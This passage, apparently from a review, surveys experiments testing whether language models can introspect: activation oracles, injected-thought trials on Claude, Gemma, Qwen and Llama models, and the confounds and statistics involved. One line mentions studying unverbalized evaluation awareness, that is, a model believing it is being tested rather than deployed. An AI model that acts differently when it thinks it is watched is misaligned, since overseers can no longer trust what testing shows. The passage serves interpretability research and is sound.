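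*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that even a correct answer can mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the source text from the activations and answer from that text. For example, if it recovers "The patient has a fever", it can answer "medicine" without having read a separate representation of medicine. The paper introduces AObench, a set of tests meant to be robust to this problem, and recommends stronger injections than the usual norm-matched ones.

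The wording of the question also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour the option it read last.

### Anthropic's injected-thought trials

In another kind of test, researchers steer the model while asking it whether it notices anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran such tests on nine Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had announced the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

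In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 random words, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. He injected the resulting vector from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the answer. Control trials used the same prompt with no injection.

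Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. A success had to meet four criteria:

- The answer claims to detect an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It makes the claim before mentioning the concept.
- It is coherent.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Other models did worse, and their success rates weren't closely related to their general ability. Lindsey reports no false alarms in 100 control trials for the models Anthropic had released. Some unreleased variants, trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none.

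Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections usually led to a denial, and stronger ones took over the answer, as in ordinary steering. With the vector for "vegetables", Opus 4.1 wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". A concept judge would give that answer a good score even though it fails as a report of the injected feature.

### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports a detection, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for control trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for two versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025.

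| Version | Claims with an injection | Claims without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | 39% | 0% |

The base and instruction-tuned models have almost the same hit rate, but only the instruction-tuned model's answers depend on whether there was an injection. If half of all trials are injections, the base model is right about 49% of the time when it reports one, which is no better than chance. Lindsey likewise found that base models had fairly high false-alarm rates and showed no net success.

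A lenient judge can raise the hit rate even when the model is no better at detecting injections. Suppose a model clearly claims to detect an injection in 20 of 100 injection trials and in none of 100 control trials. In another 25 trials of each kind, it gives a vague answer, such as "there may be a faint pull towards something".

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20% | 45% |
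| False alarms | 0% | 25% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 4.0 points | 6.6 points |

The lenient judge more than doubles the hit rate but leaves the difference unchanged and makes it less precise.

A judge's leniency about the concept's name is harder to correct because control trials have no correct concept to name. Suppose that 10 of the 20 clear claims name the concept and the other 10 mention only "something about nature or time". A judge given the target "trees" may accept the vague answers, which raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. Having the judge score the same answers against a concept that wasn't injected would expose this leniency.

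### Saying "bread" without detecting anything

Injecting "bread" makes the word more likely in any answer. If someone asks a steered model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "bread" simply because that is now the most probable word. The model's answer is correct, but it may not have represented anything about its own state before it produced the word. Lindsey makes this point with an injection of "love".

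For a trial to succeed, the model has to say that it detects an injection before it names the injected concept. A higher probability for words about bread doesn't directly explain why an answer begins with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 started to deny any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, and then changed its answer. It could have inferred the injection from its own text.

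Even a model that claims a detection before mentioning bread may be making the claim only because it gives an opening to mention bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tested a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Their models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

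Another possibility is that the injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. Control trials can't rule this out because they have no injection, so the test is to ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" during injection. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to such questions more often. But Macar and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injection favoured "yes" about equally for the introspection question and for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?".

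The unrelated questions also need to be hard enough, because injection may barely affect the answers to easy ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. On confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability rose by up to 25.8 points. The largest rise for the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under some prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions.

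Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions much closer to the original question. At one of the better settings for detection in Qwen3-235B, the steered model reported in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the original question. But at many other layers, the model was just as likely to say "yes" when asked whether a different model had received an injection, so high detection rates at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

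### Detection without the right name

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The ranges in the table run from the worst layer to the best, counting only coherent answers.

| Model | Claimed a detection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

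There were few control trials. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, and zero in 50 with one of nearly 6%. Detection rates at the best layers are far above these levels, but those at the worst layers aren't.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If Qwen answered "apple" for a feature labelled "fruit", the answer would look like a success but would be almost no evidence that Qwen could read the concept. If the model could read the concept, its wrong answers should usually be related to that concept.

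Three further tests support the view that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is:

- **Giving away the concept.** Before the question, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept's name, such as "Bread.". Correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. There were still no false alarms on the control trials.
- **Stopping early.** When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rates barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often after injections at the middle and later layers.
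- **Timing.** Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35, as if continued steering had gradually brought out the word.

They had also told their LLM judge to be "extremely lenient" about whether a name was correct, and found that it was sometimes too permissive. For the test that stopped the injection early, they instead searched the answers for the concept's name.

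Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model retains information about which concept it received. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could use only its stored computations from that turn. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it doesn't help every model.

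They then gave the Qwen model a list of the nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end. With the best prompt, it correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being steered towards its name. The stored computations could raise the probability of choosing "programming" from the list for the same reason they would raise the probability of the word in a story.

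Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B has largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. Detection worked best when they injected at the middle layers. To measure naming on its own, they started the answer with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. Naming worked better at later layers. They also found features that promote the answer "No" by default and become less active after injections in many different directions, so a circuit like this can detect an injection without identifying it.

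Training may also hide some of the ability. Removing the direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A vector trained to improve these reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms. A low hit rate under an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show how much a model could report.

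### Unusual prompts reported as injections

If a model can detect only that something is unusual, it should confuse an injection with a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a condition in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. The table shows how often three models claimed an injection when the only other answer available was that nothing had happened.

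| Model | No manipulation | Real injection | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. These reports were partly reasonable, since the model had no other way to report that someone was manipulating it. The researchers therefore added prompt manipulation as a third option, but the models still didn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

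With one wording of the three-way question, Llama 3.1 70B weakly distinguished injections from obsessive prompts. It reported an injection in 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of obsessive-prompt trials, but much of this gap arose because it more often reported no manipulation after the obsessive prompt. When it did report a manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after the prompt. The rates varied a lot between concepts.

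A model might pass this test with a very simple mechanism. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state's norm exceeds a threshold. This rule could detect most injections without representing anything about the model's own processing. The researchers suggest testing for such a rule with cases where the norm is high without an injection and cases where an injection leaves the norm unchanged.
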